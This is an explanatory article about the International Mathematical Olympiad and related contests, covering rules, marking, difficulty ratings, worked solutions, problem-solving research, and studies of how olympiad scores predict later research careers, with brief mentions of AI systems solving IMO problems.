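# Competition mathematics, research mathematics and AI

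## How do mathematics competitions work?

Competition mathematics is the solving of hard, self-contained problems within a time limit. Competitors are mostly school pupils and undergraduates, and they work with pen and paper, without books or computers. The setters of a competition problem (or olympiad problem) already know a solution, which needs only a limited, agreed body of mathematics. An open problem, by contrast, is a question that nobody has yet answered. The best-known contest is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which began in 1959 and now draws school pupils from more than a hundred countries. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies have tested their systems on IMO problems, and in July 2026 AI systems scored full marks on them for the first time.

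### The International Mathematical Olympiad

Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), a country may send up to six contestants, who must still have been at school the previous December. They sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours, an average of ninety minutes per problem. Contestants may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no calculators, tables or notes. They work alone and write in their own languages. Each problem is worth up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

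Most problems are in algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things), geometry, or number theory (the study of whole numbers). Some ask for a proof of a given statement and others for a number or a formula, but the markers judge the whole written argument either way. Epoch AI, a research group that follows progress in AI, noted ahead of the 2025 contest that a correct answer without a proof earns at most one of the seven points. All IMO problems are therefore proof problems. In a final-answer problem, only a short answer, such as a number, counts.

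The problems normally get harder over each day, so Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest and Problems 3 and 6 the hardest. The British team's 2026 scores, listed in the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), follow this pattern. All six members earned full marks on Problems 1 and 4. One member also earned full marks on Problems 3 and 6, but none of the other five scored more than one point on either.

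### Choosing and marking the problems

Every participating country except the host may submit up to six problems, with solutions, that no other competition has used. The host appoints a committee to cut these proposals down to a shortlist. The Jury, which consists of the team leaders and a chair, then votes on the six to use. From that point the leaders know the problems, so they live apart from their teams and may not communicate with them until the second paper is over.

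The Jury has little time to study the shortlist. In 2026 the leaders received it on 10 July, and the contestants sat the first paper on 15 July. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, complained in *MOHS was a mistake* (2024) that a few days is not enough to work through more than thirty problems, and that many of the Jury's decisions are haphazard as a result.

Marking at the IMO is called coordination. Before the contest, markers supplied by the host, called coordinators, write a marking scheme for each problem that sets out how many points each kind of partial progress is worth, and the Jury approves it. Afterwards, the leader and deputy leader of each team read their own contestants' scripts, the coordinators read the same scripts independently, and the two sides meet to agree on a score. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the head marker for that problem, then, if necessary, to the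 chief coordinator and finally to the Jury. Because the coordinators come from the host, the leaders of the country that proposed a problem mark the host team's solutions to it.

*IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) describes Chen's work as a coordinator. In 2024 Chen was assigned Problem 5, in which a snail named Turbo must cross a grid of 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no two monsters share a column. Meeting a monster sends Turbo back to the top, and contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that is always enough, which is three. The coordinators first solved the problem themselves and classified every strategy that achieves the minimum, so they knew roughly what any correct solution had to look like. Two items in the marking scheme mattered for almost all scripts. One gave a point for the idea behind the easier of two cases, and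 the other gave a point for the idea behind the harder. Chen read scripts from three in the afternoon until one in the morning, often following solutions in unfamiliar languages from the drawings alone. Most of the scripts scored 0, 1 or 7.

### Medals, and the 2026 contest

Under the regulations, gold, silver and bronze medals are awarded in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, and the total may not exceed half the contestants unless two thirds of the Jury agree. The score needed for a medal therefore depends on the difficulty of the paper and the strength of the field. According to Epoch AI, four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten years before 2025, and five were needed in the other seven.

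The 2026 IMO, held in Shanghai, had 666 contestants from 117 countries, both records, according to *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which organises the US team. The Jury could not award medals to exactly half of the contestants (333) because too many had the same score. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) shows that the Jury had to choose between 313 and 349 medals. It awarded 349, of which 55 were gold, 105 silver and 189 bronze.

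A gold medal required 29 points, silver 23 and bronze 16. One British contestant won gold with four complete solutions and one extra point. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) lists two teammates who each solved two problems completely, earned one more point, and tied for 350th place with 15 points, one short of a medal. They received honourable mentions, which go to anyone without a medal who solves at least one problem completely. Only seven contestants scored 42, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*.

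### Other contests, and where they came from

Some North American contests also often appear in work on AI. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has fifteen questions in three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. It is a final-answer contest, so marking it takes no judgement. The United States of America Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is a proof contest with the same format as the IMO and comparable difficulty, and it helps select the US team for the IMO.

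The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, or Putnam, is for undergraduates. It also asks for proofs, but at a much quicker pace. Chen's *Math Contest FAQs* gives the format as two three-hour sessions of six problems each, or half an hour per problem. The Putnam replaces school-style classical geometry with calculus, linear and abstract algebra, and a little real analysis (the rigorous theory behind calculus).

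Modern contests of this kind began in Hungary in 1894, according to Falk de Losada and Taylor's *Perspectives on mathematics competitions and their relationship with mathematics education* (2022). That year the country launched the Eötvös Competition, a project of the physicist and education minister Loránd Eötvös, and a student journal called KöMaL. Falk de Losada and Taylor link the timing to changes in mathematical research, which became so abstract and specialised over the nineteenth century that school pupils could no longer attempt its open problems. So teachers wanted new, difficult problems that needed only elementary tools.

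One of the Hungarian problems, from 1940, shows what these questions can be like. A collection contains objects of at least two colours and at least two shapes, and the task is to prove that two of the objects differ in both colour and shape. The proof starts with two objects of different colours. If their shapes also differ, the proof is done. If they have the same shape, some third object has another shape. Its colour cannot match both of the first two, so it differs in both colour and shape from at least one of them. The proof requires only careful thought, but a pupil who has never seen a similar problem may still be stuck for an hour.

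Olympiads in Leningrad and Moscow followed in the 1930s, and the Putnam began in 1938. Romania hosted the first IMO in 1959, with seven countries taking part. It has taken place every year since except 1980.

### Rating the difficulty of a problem

Average scores are an unreliable guide to how hard an olympiad problem is. Contestants face problems in sets of three, so a nasty second problem can use up the time they needed for the third, and some marking schemes are more generous than others. An alternative is expert judgement, and the version in widest use is a personal one. Chen (2025), in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, rates every IMO problem since 2000 in steps of five points, from 0 upward. The main landmarks are these:

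| MOHS rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Too easy for the IMO |
| 5 | Very easy: the least that could appear at the IMO |
| 25 | Medium: comfortable as Problem 2 or 5 |
| 40 | Hard: too tough for Problem 2 or 5 |
| 50 | "Brutal": the hardest problem still usable in a timed exam, with perhaps fewer than five solvers |
| 55–60 | Unsuitable for an exam, most often because the solution is too long |

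The ratings measure difficulty for a well-trained student who knows the standard techniques. Fiddly details raise a problem's rating even when the main idea is simple, because contestants have to get them right to earn the marks. Ratings don't always match scores. At the 2017 IMO, contestants averaged 2.3 points on Problem 2 and 0.04 on Problem 3, but Chen rates both at 40. Chen thinks the marking scheme for Problem 2 awarded points too easily, and that contestants spent so long on it that few had time left for Problem 3. Many of Chen's students have since solved Problem 3 when given it on its own.

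The MOHS ratings are one person's opinion, as Chen says repeatedly. In *MOHS was a mistake*, Chen regretted the endless arguments the ratings had caused among students and advised the more advanced ones to ignore the scale. Researchers still use it. Epoch AI, for instance, has merged it with another set of ratings to place AIME, USAMO and IMO problems on a single scale.

The 2025 IMO had problems at both ends of the difficulty scale. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) lists Chen's ratings for the six problems as 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50, whereas a normal year has two easy, two medium and two hard problems.

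Problem 1, rated 5, is about the points (a, b) with positive whole-number coordinates and a + b ≤ n + 1, where n is at least 3. These form a triangle with n points along each side. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. Suppose n different lines cover all the points. The problem is to find every possible number of sunny lines among them.

The answer is 0, 1 or 3. The key step of the proof in Chen (2025), *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, is that when n is 4 or more, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The edge of the triangle contains 3(n − 1) points, and a line that does not run along a side passes through at most two of them. If none of the n lines ran along a side, they would cover at most 2n edge points, which is fewer than 3(n − 1) when n ≥ 4. Removing the line that runs along a side leaves a triangle one size smaller, covered by one fewer line.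 The number of sunny lines stays the same because the removed line was not sunny. Repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3, where there are six points and three lines.

That leaves two cases. If one line runs along a side, the other two must cover the remaining three points, which form a smaller triangle. One of them goes through two of those points and so is not sunny. The other may or may not be, so there are 0 or 1 sunny lines. If no line runs along a side, each line must cover exactly two of the six points. The only way is to join each corner to the middle of the opposite side, which makes all three lines sunny. Adding the side lines back one at a time gives the same counts for a larger n.

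Problem 6, rated 50, is at least as easy to state. Matilda has a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares and lays rectangular tiles on it along the grid lines, without overlaps, so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. What is the smallest number of tiles she needs? An obvious approach is to leave the diagonal uncovered and fill each row on either side of it with one long strip. That takes 2024 strips on each side, or 4048 in all. The minimum is 2112, which is 2025 + 2 × 45 − 3, where 45 is the square root of 2025. A contestant has to find an arrangement of 2112 tiles, though nothing in the question suggests one, and then prove that no arrangement uses fewer. Only two other IMO problems since 2000 have a rating of 50.

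### Research mathematics, and some terms from AI

Research mathematicians work on open problems, with no time limit and no guarantee that they can find an answer. They look for questions worth asking, try out examples, state conjectures (claims they believe but cannot yet prove), invent definitions, and prove theorems, which they publish in papers for other mathematicians to check and build on. Falk de Losada and Taylor point out that newcomers generally need several years of university study before starting on an open problem, because the work is so specialised. They also cite Timothy Gowers, who won a gold medal at the 1981 IMO and later a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Gowers divides the subject into theory building and problem solving, and says that all mathematicians do both but most care more about one.

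A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and write arguments in ordinary language. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted toward the attempts that earn a reward. In mathematics, the reward has often depended on a short final answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. According to *MathArena* (2025), a study that tests language models on newly held contests, the most widely used mathematics benchmarks simply compare a model's output with a known answer. A formal proof is a proof written in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step.

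## What skills does an olympiad problem call on?

Problem 3 of the 2025 IMO, proposed by Lorenzo Sarria of Colombia, is a convenient example because its solution fits on a page, needs little beyond standard facts about prime numbers, and involves several different kinds of work. It was also easier than most third problems. Chen, who blogs as vEnhance and was one of its markers, solved it within an hour, but normally feels lucky to solve a Problem 3 or 6 at all in four and a half hours.

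### One problem, worked in full

Let f be a function that assigns a positive whole number f(n) to each positive whole number n, such that f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for every a and b, where ^ marks a power. The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function and every n. The proof below is Chen's, with one small variation from leanprover-community's *IMO 2025 Q3*, a computer-checked Lean version of the same argument.

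A sensible first step is to try simple functions. If f(n) = n for every n, the expression becomes b^a − b^a = 0, which every number divides, so this function qualifies and c is at least 1. The constant function f(n) = 1 also qualifies, because 1 divides everything. But f(n) = 2n fails, because with a = b = 1, the number 2 would have to divide 1 − 2^2 = −3. The remaining question is whether some less obvious function grows faster than n.

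The condition holds for every a and b, so the solver can choose values that simplify it. Setting both equal to n shows that f(n) divides n^n − f(n)^f(n). Since f(n) divides the second term, it also divides n^n. Every prime factor of f(n) is therefore a prime factor of n. In particular, if p is prime, then f(p) is either 1 or a power of p.

This suggests looking more closely at primes. Suppose f(q) > 1 for some prime q. Then f(q) is a power of q, so q divides it. Setting a = q and b = n shows that q divides n^q − f(n)^f(q). Here the solver needs a standard tool, Fermat's little theorem, by which x^q and x leave the same remainder when divided by q. The theorem lets the solver replace n^q by n and, after repeated use, f(n)^f(q) by f(n). So q divides n − f(n) for every n.

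It helps to notice that n − f(n) does not depend on q. If f(q) > 1 for infinitely many primes q, then all of these primes divide n − f(n). Only 0 has infinitely many prime divisors, so f(n) = n for every n. For any other function, f(q) = 1 for all sufficiently large primes q.

The solver can now extend this to every odd prime p. By Dirichlet's theorem on primes, there is a prime q that leaves remainder 2 on division by p and is large enough that f(q) = 1. Setting a = p and b = q shows that f(p) divides q^p − 1. By Fermat's theorem, q^p − 1 leaves the same remainder as q − 1 on division by p, which is 1, so p does not divide it. Since f(p) is 1 or a power of p, it must be 1. The argument fails for p = 2 because every large prime leaves remainder 1 on division by 2, which is why 2 plays a special part in the rest of the solution.

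Next, suppose an odd prime p divides f(n) for some n. Since f(p) = 1, setting a = n and b = p shows that f(n) divides p^n − 1. Then p would also divide p^n − 1, which is impossible because p divides p^n. So f(n) has no odd prime factors and must be a power of 2. When n is odd, f(n) also divides the odd number n^n, so it is 1.

The remaining step is to find how large that power of 2 can be. Setting b = 3 shows that f(n) divides 3^n − 1. The first few even values of n give 3^2 − 1 = 8, 3^4 − 1 = 16 × 5, 3^6 − 1 = 8 × 91 and 3^8 − 1 = 32 × 205. For even n, the largest power of 2 that divides 3^n − 1 seems to be four times the largest that divides n.

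Well-trained contestants know this as a case of the "lifting the exponent" lemma, but it has a short proof. If n = 2m with m odd, then 3^n − 1 = 9^m − 1 = 8 × (1 + 9 + … + 9^(m−1)). The bracket is a sum of an odd number of odd terms, so it is odd, and the largest power of 2 is 8. Doubling any even n multiplies 3^n − 1 by 3^n + 1, which is twice an odd number, so each doubling adds exactly one factor of 2. Hence f(n) is at most four times the largest power of 2 dividing n, and f(n) ≤ 4n. (Chen's notes use b = 5, which leads to the same bound.)

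This proves that c = 4 is large enough, but a smaller constant might also work. To rule that out, the solver has to build a function that reaches the bound. The function can't take the largest value the bound permits at every even n, because f(2) would then be 8, and f(2) must divide 2^2 = 4. It only needs to reach the bound at one n. Let f(n) = 1 for odd n, f(4) = 16, and f(n) = 2 for every other even n. If a is odd, f(a) = 1, which divides everything. If a is even but not 4, then 2 has to divide b^a − f(b)^2, and it does, because b and f(b) are both odd or both even. If a = 4, then 16 has to divide b^4 − f(b)^16. For even b, 16 divides both terms. For odd b, f(b) = 1, and 16 divides b^4 − 1 = (b^2 − 1)(b^2 + 1), because 8 divides the first factor and 2 divides the second. Since f(4) = 4 × 4, no constant below 4 works, and the answer is 4.

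Contestants also had to write this out without gaps, and the marking was strict. According to vEnhance, some students' proofs that f(p) = 1 covered only large primes or relied on an extra assumption. Others miscounted the powers of 2 and got too small a value of c, or gave a construction whose only mistake was setting f(2) = 8. The markers had to check whether each claim was about some prime, all sufficiently large primes or all odd primes.

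### Heuristics and control

Most of these moves have names in the literature on problem solving. The mathematician George Pólya described many of them in *How to Solve It* (1945) and later books, such as examining special cases, looking for a pattern, and solving an easier related problem first. General strategies like these, which often help but don't guarantee a solution, are called heuristics.

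Mathematicians recognised their own habits in Pólya's books, but for decades teachers could not get students to use the strategies effectively. Alan Schoenfeld, who studies mathematics education at Berkeley, explains in *Reflections on Problem Solving Theory and Practice* (2013) that Pólya's descriptions were too broad. For example, there are at least a dozen ways to make an easier related problem, and each is a separate strategy. A student can learn a specific one, such as trying n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 when a problem contains a whole number n, far more readily than the general advice.

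Schoenfeld's *Mathematical Problem Solving* (1985) traces success or failure on a problem to one or more of four factors: what the solver knows, which heuristics they can use, control (how well they monitor and redirect their effort), and what they believe about mathematics and themselves. In Problem 3, Fermat's theorem is knowledge, substituting special values is a heuristic, and noticing that testing primes gives information and continuing to use them is control.

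Schoenfeld's evidence came largely from watching people work, alone or in pairs, on problems they had not seen before. One problem was to choose three points on a circle so that the triangle they form has the largest possible area, and to justify the choice. The slides *Learning to Think Mathematically* describe two students who guessed, correctly, that the triangle should be equilateral. They were still calculating its area twenty minutes later. When Schoenfeld asked how the area would help them, they could not say. It would not have helped, because knowing the area of one triangle does not show that the others are smaller. A better approach is to fix two corners and slide the third around the circle. The area is greatest when the two sides that meet at the moving corner are equal, so any triangle with unequal sides can be made larger.

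These students were typical. Schoenfeld recorded more than a hundred videotapes of college and high school students attempting unfamiliar problems, and SERC, a science education centre at Carleton College, describes this kind of persistence as closer to the norm than the exception. Effective solvers, by contrast, kept checking whether they were making progress and changed direction if they were not. Failure to do this is easy to miss in ordinary schoolwork, because in a test on quadratic equations it is obvious which formula to use.

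Beliefs can do similar damage. Schoenfeld reports that students who had only worked short exercises came to think that any problem can be solved in five minutes, and gave up on problems they might have solved with more time. Another common belief, listed in SERC's *Competencies in Problem-Solving Domains*, is that formal proof has nothing to do with discovery. Chen describes the opposite experience in *Math Contest FAQs*, restructuring arguments while writing them up and sometimes finding only then that a solution does not work.

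Schoenfeld also taught a university course in problem solving, and students could solve harder unfamiliar problems after it than before. Some of the research behind this was very small, such as Schoenfeld's 1979 study of seven college students, *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance*. None of this work was about olympiad contestants, who are far more practised than Schoenfeld's students. However, several of the limitations Schoenfeld lists, such as set problems, a short time and little contact with other people, are also conditions of the IMO.

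### An olympiad solver's own record

Much of the evidence about the skills olympiad-level solvers use comes from their own accounts. Steve Newman, a member of the US team in 1983 and 1984, took notes while attempting Problem 3 of the 2024 IMO and published them as *What It's Like To Solve a Math Olympiad Problem* (2024). The problem starts with any finite list of positive whole numbers. Each new number added to the list is the number of times the previous one has appeared so far. Starting from a single 1, the list runs 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1 and so on. Solvers must prove that either the numbers in odd positions or those in even positions eventually repeat in a cycle.

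Newman worked out that first example, guessed that 1 always becomes the most frequent number, and tried to prove it. After failing, Newman tested more examples and found that the guess was false for the list that starts 1, 2, 2, where 2 appears as often as 1. With no plan left, Newman proved whatever seemed provable, including that small and large numbers eventually alternate. Newman also tried to measure how "unsettled" the list was and show that the measure must fall, but made no progress and dropped the idea.

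The solution came from a change of representation. Newman made a table of how often each small number had appeared and looked only at the differences between these counts. The differences stay within fixed limits, so only finitely many patterns are possible. Each pattern determines the next, so once a pattern recurs, everything after it repeats.

Newman estimated that the whole attempt took two or three times as long as a contestant would have had. It shows control on a problem where most of the first ideas were wrong. But it is one person's account of their own thinking, and psychologists have reason to distrust such accounts. Schoenfeld's 1992 survey, *Learning to think mathematically*, describes how early laboratories that relied on self-reports tended to get reports that matched their own theories.

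### The store of known techniques

Schoenfeld defines a problem as a task for which the person attempting it knows no method. Solving a hundred equations in a hundred unknowns by hand is tedious, but it isn't a problem for someone who knows the procedure. So whether an olympiad question is a problem in this sense depends on who is attempting it, and much of a contestant's training goes into making more questions familiar.

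According to Chen's *Some Thoughts on Olympiad Material Design*, most olympiad solutions rest on one or two main ideas, and a solver who has the main idea can usually fill in the details. Chen therefore summarises each solved problem in a few sentences and groups it with others that feel similar. Chen has ten groups for geometry, including angle chasing, similar triangles and complex numbers, and a new diagram often suggests one of them before Chen can say why.

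Some groups of problems cut across the usual topics. One of Chen's, called "Global", collects problems that can be solved by adding everything up at once. In an example from 2013, nine numbers have average m, and the task is to find the smallest possible number of triples among them whose sum is at least 3m. The solver can consider every way to split the nine into three triples, rather than tracking individual numbers. In each split, the three sums add up to 9m, so at least one triple qualifies. There are 280 splits and each triple occurs in 10 of them, so at least 28 triples qualify. Making one number 8 and the other eight −1 gives exactly 28. Chen credits practice on problems like this for solving Problem 2 of the 2016 IMO, which is about filling a square table with letters and looks quite different.

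A reader of Chen's post pointed out a parallel with a study by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, in which undergraduates sorted mechanics problems by visible features, such as springs or inclined planes, while experts sorted them by the physical principle needed. The experts also spent longer deciding what kind of problem they had before they began to solve it.

Some problems are hard to train for, though. Chen finds little to teach about functional equations, in which the unknown is a function (as in the 2025 Problem 3), because they often have no main idea to remember. Chen has also found no good way to prepare students for a problem like the "windmill", a 2011 IMO problem about a line that pivots from point to point, because its solution resembles nothing in their training.

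### Four and a half hours

A contestant also has to divide the time between three problems. *Math Contest FAQs* recommends spending twenty minutes on Problem 3, then twenty on Problem 2, before choosing where to work. The problems are not reliably ordered by difficulty, and contestants differ in what they find hard, so some score 0, 0 and 7 on the three problems of a day. Contestants who never read a hard problem also miss any partial marks they might have earned on it. Chen used to ask students just to look at every problem, but found that few could bring themselves to do it under pressure, and so made the advice more specific.

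Nerves also affect the result. At the 2014 IMO, Chen's hands shook so badly that a trigonometric calculation went wrong for about an hour. After standing up for a few minutes, Chen redid it from the beginning in ten minutes.

The right time to stop working on a problem is different in training than in an exam. Chen suggests spending at least an hour on a practice problem and continuing for as long as new ideas keep coming. Chen once spent four hours trying to repair a student's faulty solution to a problem Chen had solved ten years earlier, and considers the time well spent. In an exam, the same curiosity could leave a contestant without time for two other problems.

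### Abstraction, creativity and depth

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI identifies three sources of difficulty in hard IMO problems: abstraction (deriving general truths), creativity (coming up with something new) and depth (the number of steps in the solution). Problem 3 from 2025 has some depth but needs little creativity. Burnham says that doing the obvious thing works, and the AI systems that solved it used the same approach as people. Problem 1 from that year depends on a single insight. Problem 6, the tiling problem, needs a great deal of all three.

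These judgements are informal, and nobody has a scale for them. Creativity is particularly hard to judge because an idea that is new to one contestant may be familiar to another. Someone who had never seen an argument that adds everything up at once would have to invent one to solve the problem of the nine numbers, whereas Chen's students would recognise it. The windmill problem seems to have required creativity even from well-trained contestants, but a student who has studied its solution may find the next problem of that type less original.

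### Training and aptitude

National teams train intensively. In 2026 the British Mathematical Olympiad chose a squad of eleven at a camp in Cambridge, then gave them more training and tests before picking the six who would go to Shanghai. An Irish medallist told the Cork Independent (2025) that Ireland had held at least six camps that year, and that working in a group helped far more than working alone. Ireland's team scored 127 points in 2025, beating its previous record by more than 40, and finished in the top half of the table for the first time. The exam was unusually accessible that year, which explains some of the rise in points but not the higher ranking. The camps may well have helped, though a strong group of students could have produced the same result.

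Chen advises doing many problems just above one's current level and spending some time reflecting on them. Beyond that, Chen says, nobody knows a study method that reliably leads to success, and any such method would soon spread to everyone and stop giving an advantage. Chen's best guess at a predictor of success is whether a student thinks about mathematics in the shower. That could reflect enthusiasm, ability or well-chosen practice problems, and it would be hard to tell which.

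The evidence that teaching helps is strongest for skills a teacher can name, such as knowing theorems, using specific heuristics, checking progress, and writing proofs. Schoenfeld's course suggests that learning these improves results on unfamiliar problems. There is much weaker evidence that teaching helps students recognise familiar ideas faster or find unfamiliar ones. Squads select students who are already good and then give them the most training, so their success doesn't show how much is due to prior ability and how much to training. Schoenfeld's 1992 survey describes how Edward Thorndike raised a similar problem in the early twentieth century, when he challenged the belief that studying mathematics makes people better thinkers in general. His experiments found little transfer from one skill to another, and he argued that students who already reasoned well were more likely to take mathematics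 courses.

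## Do competition results predict success in research?

Although studies of contestants' later careers cannot fully separate ability from training, they agree that high scorers at the IMO are more likely than lower-scoring contestants, and far more likely than other mathematicians, to win the highest honours in research. Even so, most medallists never become research mathematicians, and most leading mathematicians succeeded without a medal.

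### Twenty years of contestants

The most detailed evidence comes from *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020), which traced all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000, counting repeat participants only in their last year. The two economists took data on doctorates from the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer database of more than 200,000 mathematicians, and on publications and citations up to 2015 from MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's database. They also recorded who had won a Fields Medal and who had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM), where an invitation to speak is an honour.

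About 22% of the contestants had a doctorate in mathematics, and a third of those doctorates came from the ten highest-ranked departments. One percent of the contestants had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, and 0.2%, or about nine people, had won a Fields Medal. Contestants averaged 3.3 publications, but one had 264 and most probably had none, since most never earned a doctorate in mathematics.

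Higher scores were associated with better outcomes on every measure. After adjusting for differences between countries and years, Agarwal and Gaule found that each additional point out of 42 was associated with a 1 percentage point greater chance of a doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A contestant with 26 points was therefore about ten percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate than one with the average score of 16. For the rarest honours, the differences were small in absolute terms but large relative to the average chance. Each point was associated with a 0.12 percentage point greater chance of speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians, so ten extra points corresponded to an increase of 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 0.9%.

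Points on the hardest problems predicted later success best. In their appendix, Agarwal and Gaule separate Problems 3 and 6, the hardest, from the other four. Each point on those two was associated with a 1.3 percentage point greater chance of earning a doctorate, compared with 0.9 for a point on the others. For the Fields Medal, the figures were 0.07 and 0.02 percentage points. These estimates are rough, and chance could account for some of the difference.

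A pattern across thousands of people can still be a poor guide to any one of them. Score, country and year together account for only about 15% of the variation in who took a doctorate, and much less of the variation in who won the top honours. Luck in the exam, such as Chen's shaking hands in 2014, would weaken the link between score and career.

Agarwal and Gaule also compared medallists who had doctorates, 145 with gold and 520 with silver or bronze, to mathematicians who had never been to the IMO. The second group was 89,068 people who earned mathematics doctorates between 1990 and 2010, including 9,049 from the top ten departments. The medallists had more publications and citations, and their lead was much larger for congress invitations and Fields Medals. A gold medallist with a doctorate was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from a top ten department.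 That figure is based on at most about nine Fields Medallists in the whole sample. It also leaves out the roughly three in five gold medallists who had no mathematics doctorate.

There is less evidence about other contests. In the slides *Young Math Talents in the U.S*, Lyu (2025) follows people who won awards at the USAMO or the Putnam. Nearly half of the USAMO group and 58% of the Putnam group took a doctorate in mathematics or a related field, such as physics, computer science or economics. USAMO gold medallists were significantly more likely to take one than students with honourable mentions, but among Putnam awardees there was no significant pattern by score or rank. This may be because Putnam awardees are all near the top of a very strong field, so the differences between them are small. Another possible reason is that they are already at university, and many will have chosen a career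 before they sit the exam.

### Major prizes

The Fields Medal goes only to mathematicians under 40, so as a measure of success it may favour people who develop early, as school contests also do. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, therefore used a wider list of 126 awards in mathematics, the sciences and engineering, including the Nobel Prizes and the Abel Prize. They checked the 2,125 people who won at least one of these awards between 2010 and 2023 against the lists of contestants at the international olympiads in mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics and biology.

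About 5% of the prizewinners had competed at one of the olympiads, and 82% of the awards that olympiad contestants won went to people from the IMO. IMO contestants won 12.6% of the mathematics prizes. They also won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than informatics or physics contestants won in all fields together. Chemistry contestants won one prize and biology contestants none. The paper then compares medallists with people who took their first degree at one of ten leading universities:

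| Group | Share who won a major science prize |
|---|---|
| IMO gold medallists | 1 in 56 |
| IMO silver medallists | about 1 in 150 |
| Caltech graduates, the best of the ten universities | 1 in 862 |
| Graduates of all ten universities | about 1 in 4,150 |

On these figures, gold medallists won prizes at about seventy times the rate of the universities' graduates. Part of that gap arises because the university figures count every graduate, including those who studied history or law. They also include people who enrolled as late as 2009 and were only in their early thirties by 2023, whereas the olympiad figures stop with the contestants of 2003. Caltech is a fairer comparison because almost all its students study science or engineering, and gold medallists still won prizes at fifteen times the rate of its graduates.

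Prize counts also depend on which fields have prizes. Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule (2026), in *The “Missing Nobels”*, argue that the system of recognition has not kept pace with modern discovery. If mathematics has more prizes for its size than biology, people who go into mathematics will look more successful. This may partly explain why the biology olympiad seems to predict so little.

Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025) revised the figures in a new version of the paper. In this version, Olympiad medallists won 10% of the most prestigious prizes, and three in 100 IMO gold medallists won one, 60 times the rate for MIT graduates. The 2024 version gave 40 times. These numbers depend on which prizes and years are counted, so the exact multiples are less certain than the finding that gold medallists win these prizes far more often than MIT graduates.

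### Two claims that sound alike

Many great mathematicians were competition medallists, but most medallists do not become great mathematicians. It is easy to confuse the share of great mathematicians who won medals with the share of medallists who become great mathematicians. Finding the second share means following medallists through their later careers, rather than checking what famous mathematicians did at school.

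Judging by who has won Fields Medals, the IMO seems very important. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), a paper about an AI system, reports that 11 of the 34 Fields Medallists from 1990 to 2022 had won gold at the IMO, including Terence Tao, Maryam Mirzakhani and Grigori Perelman. According to the IMO (2026), two of the four new medallists in July 2026, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, had also won gold, bringing the total to 13 of 38, or about a third. By comparison, IMO medallists of any colour earned fewer than 1% of mathematics doctorates, based on the numbers in *Invisible Geniuses*.

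Few IMO gold medallists go on to win major prizes. The IMO awards about 50 gold medals a year, or about 200 in the four years between sets of Fields Medals. At most four people win a Fields Medal each time, so even if all of them were former IMO gold medallists, only about one gold medallist in fifty could ever win it. In the data on major prizes, only one in 56 gold medallists had won one.

Both facts hold because gold medallists are a very small group. They can be many times more likely than other people to win a prize even though almost none of them do, and the much larger group who never competed can still win most of the prizes.

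Early and late success also overlap little in other fields. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on 34,839 leading adult scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. The world's top ten chess players under 14 and the top ten adults were nearly 90% different people. In sport, 82% of international-level juniors did not reach that level as adults, and 72% of international-level adults had not reached it as juniors.

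Güllich and colleagues also found that, among the very best adults, those who reached the highest level had on average been weaker when young than those just below them, which seems harder to reconcile with the IMO data. They had also practised their own discipline less and other disciplines more. This might be a lesson about training, but it could partly come from studying only people who reached the top. If people can get there through either early brilliance or later growth, those with neither drop out of the sample, and the slow starters who remain will be those who grew most, even if early ability helps everyone. Agarwal and Gaule avoid this problem by following all the contestants, including those who left mathematics. But they start with teenagers who were already excellent, so their data can't show how often slower starters reach the same level.

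### Does the medal itself help?

A high score might predict success because it reflects ability. It might also contribute to success by giving a student confidence or a place at a better university. Agarwal and Gaule could test part of this second explanation because medals depend on score cutoffs. In 2000, 30 points earned gold and 29 earned silver. Contestants cannot aim for a cutoff because nobody knows it until after the marking. Someone just above it is therefore probably about as good as someone just below, but has a better medal. If the medal itself matters, careers should improve suddenly at the cutoff, beyond the gradual improvement that comes with each extra point.

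Agarwal and Gaule found no such jump. Across the gold, silver and bronze boundaries, a better medal was associated with a 1.4 percentage point greater chance of a doctorate, with a standard error of 2.5 points, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about −3.5 to +6 points. Publications and citations also barely changed. At the bronze boundary alone, contestants who narrowly earned a medal were 11 points less likely to take a doctorate than those who narrowly missed one, which makes no sense as an effect of winning and may well be chance. Too few contestants scored near the gold boundary to give a useful estimate. A large benefit from the medal is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

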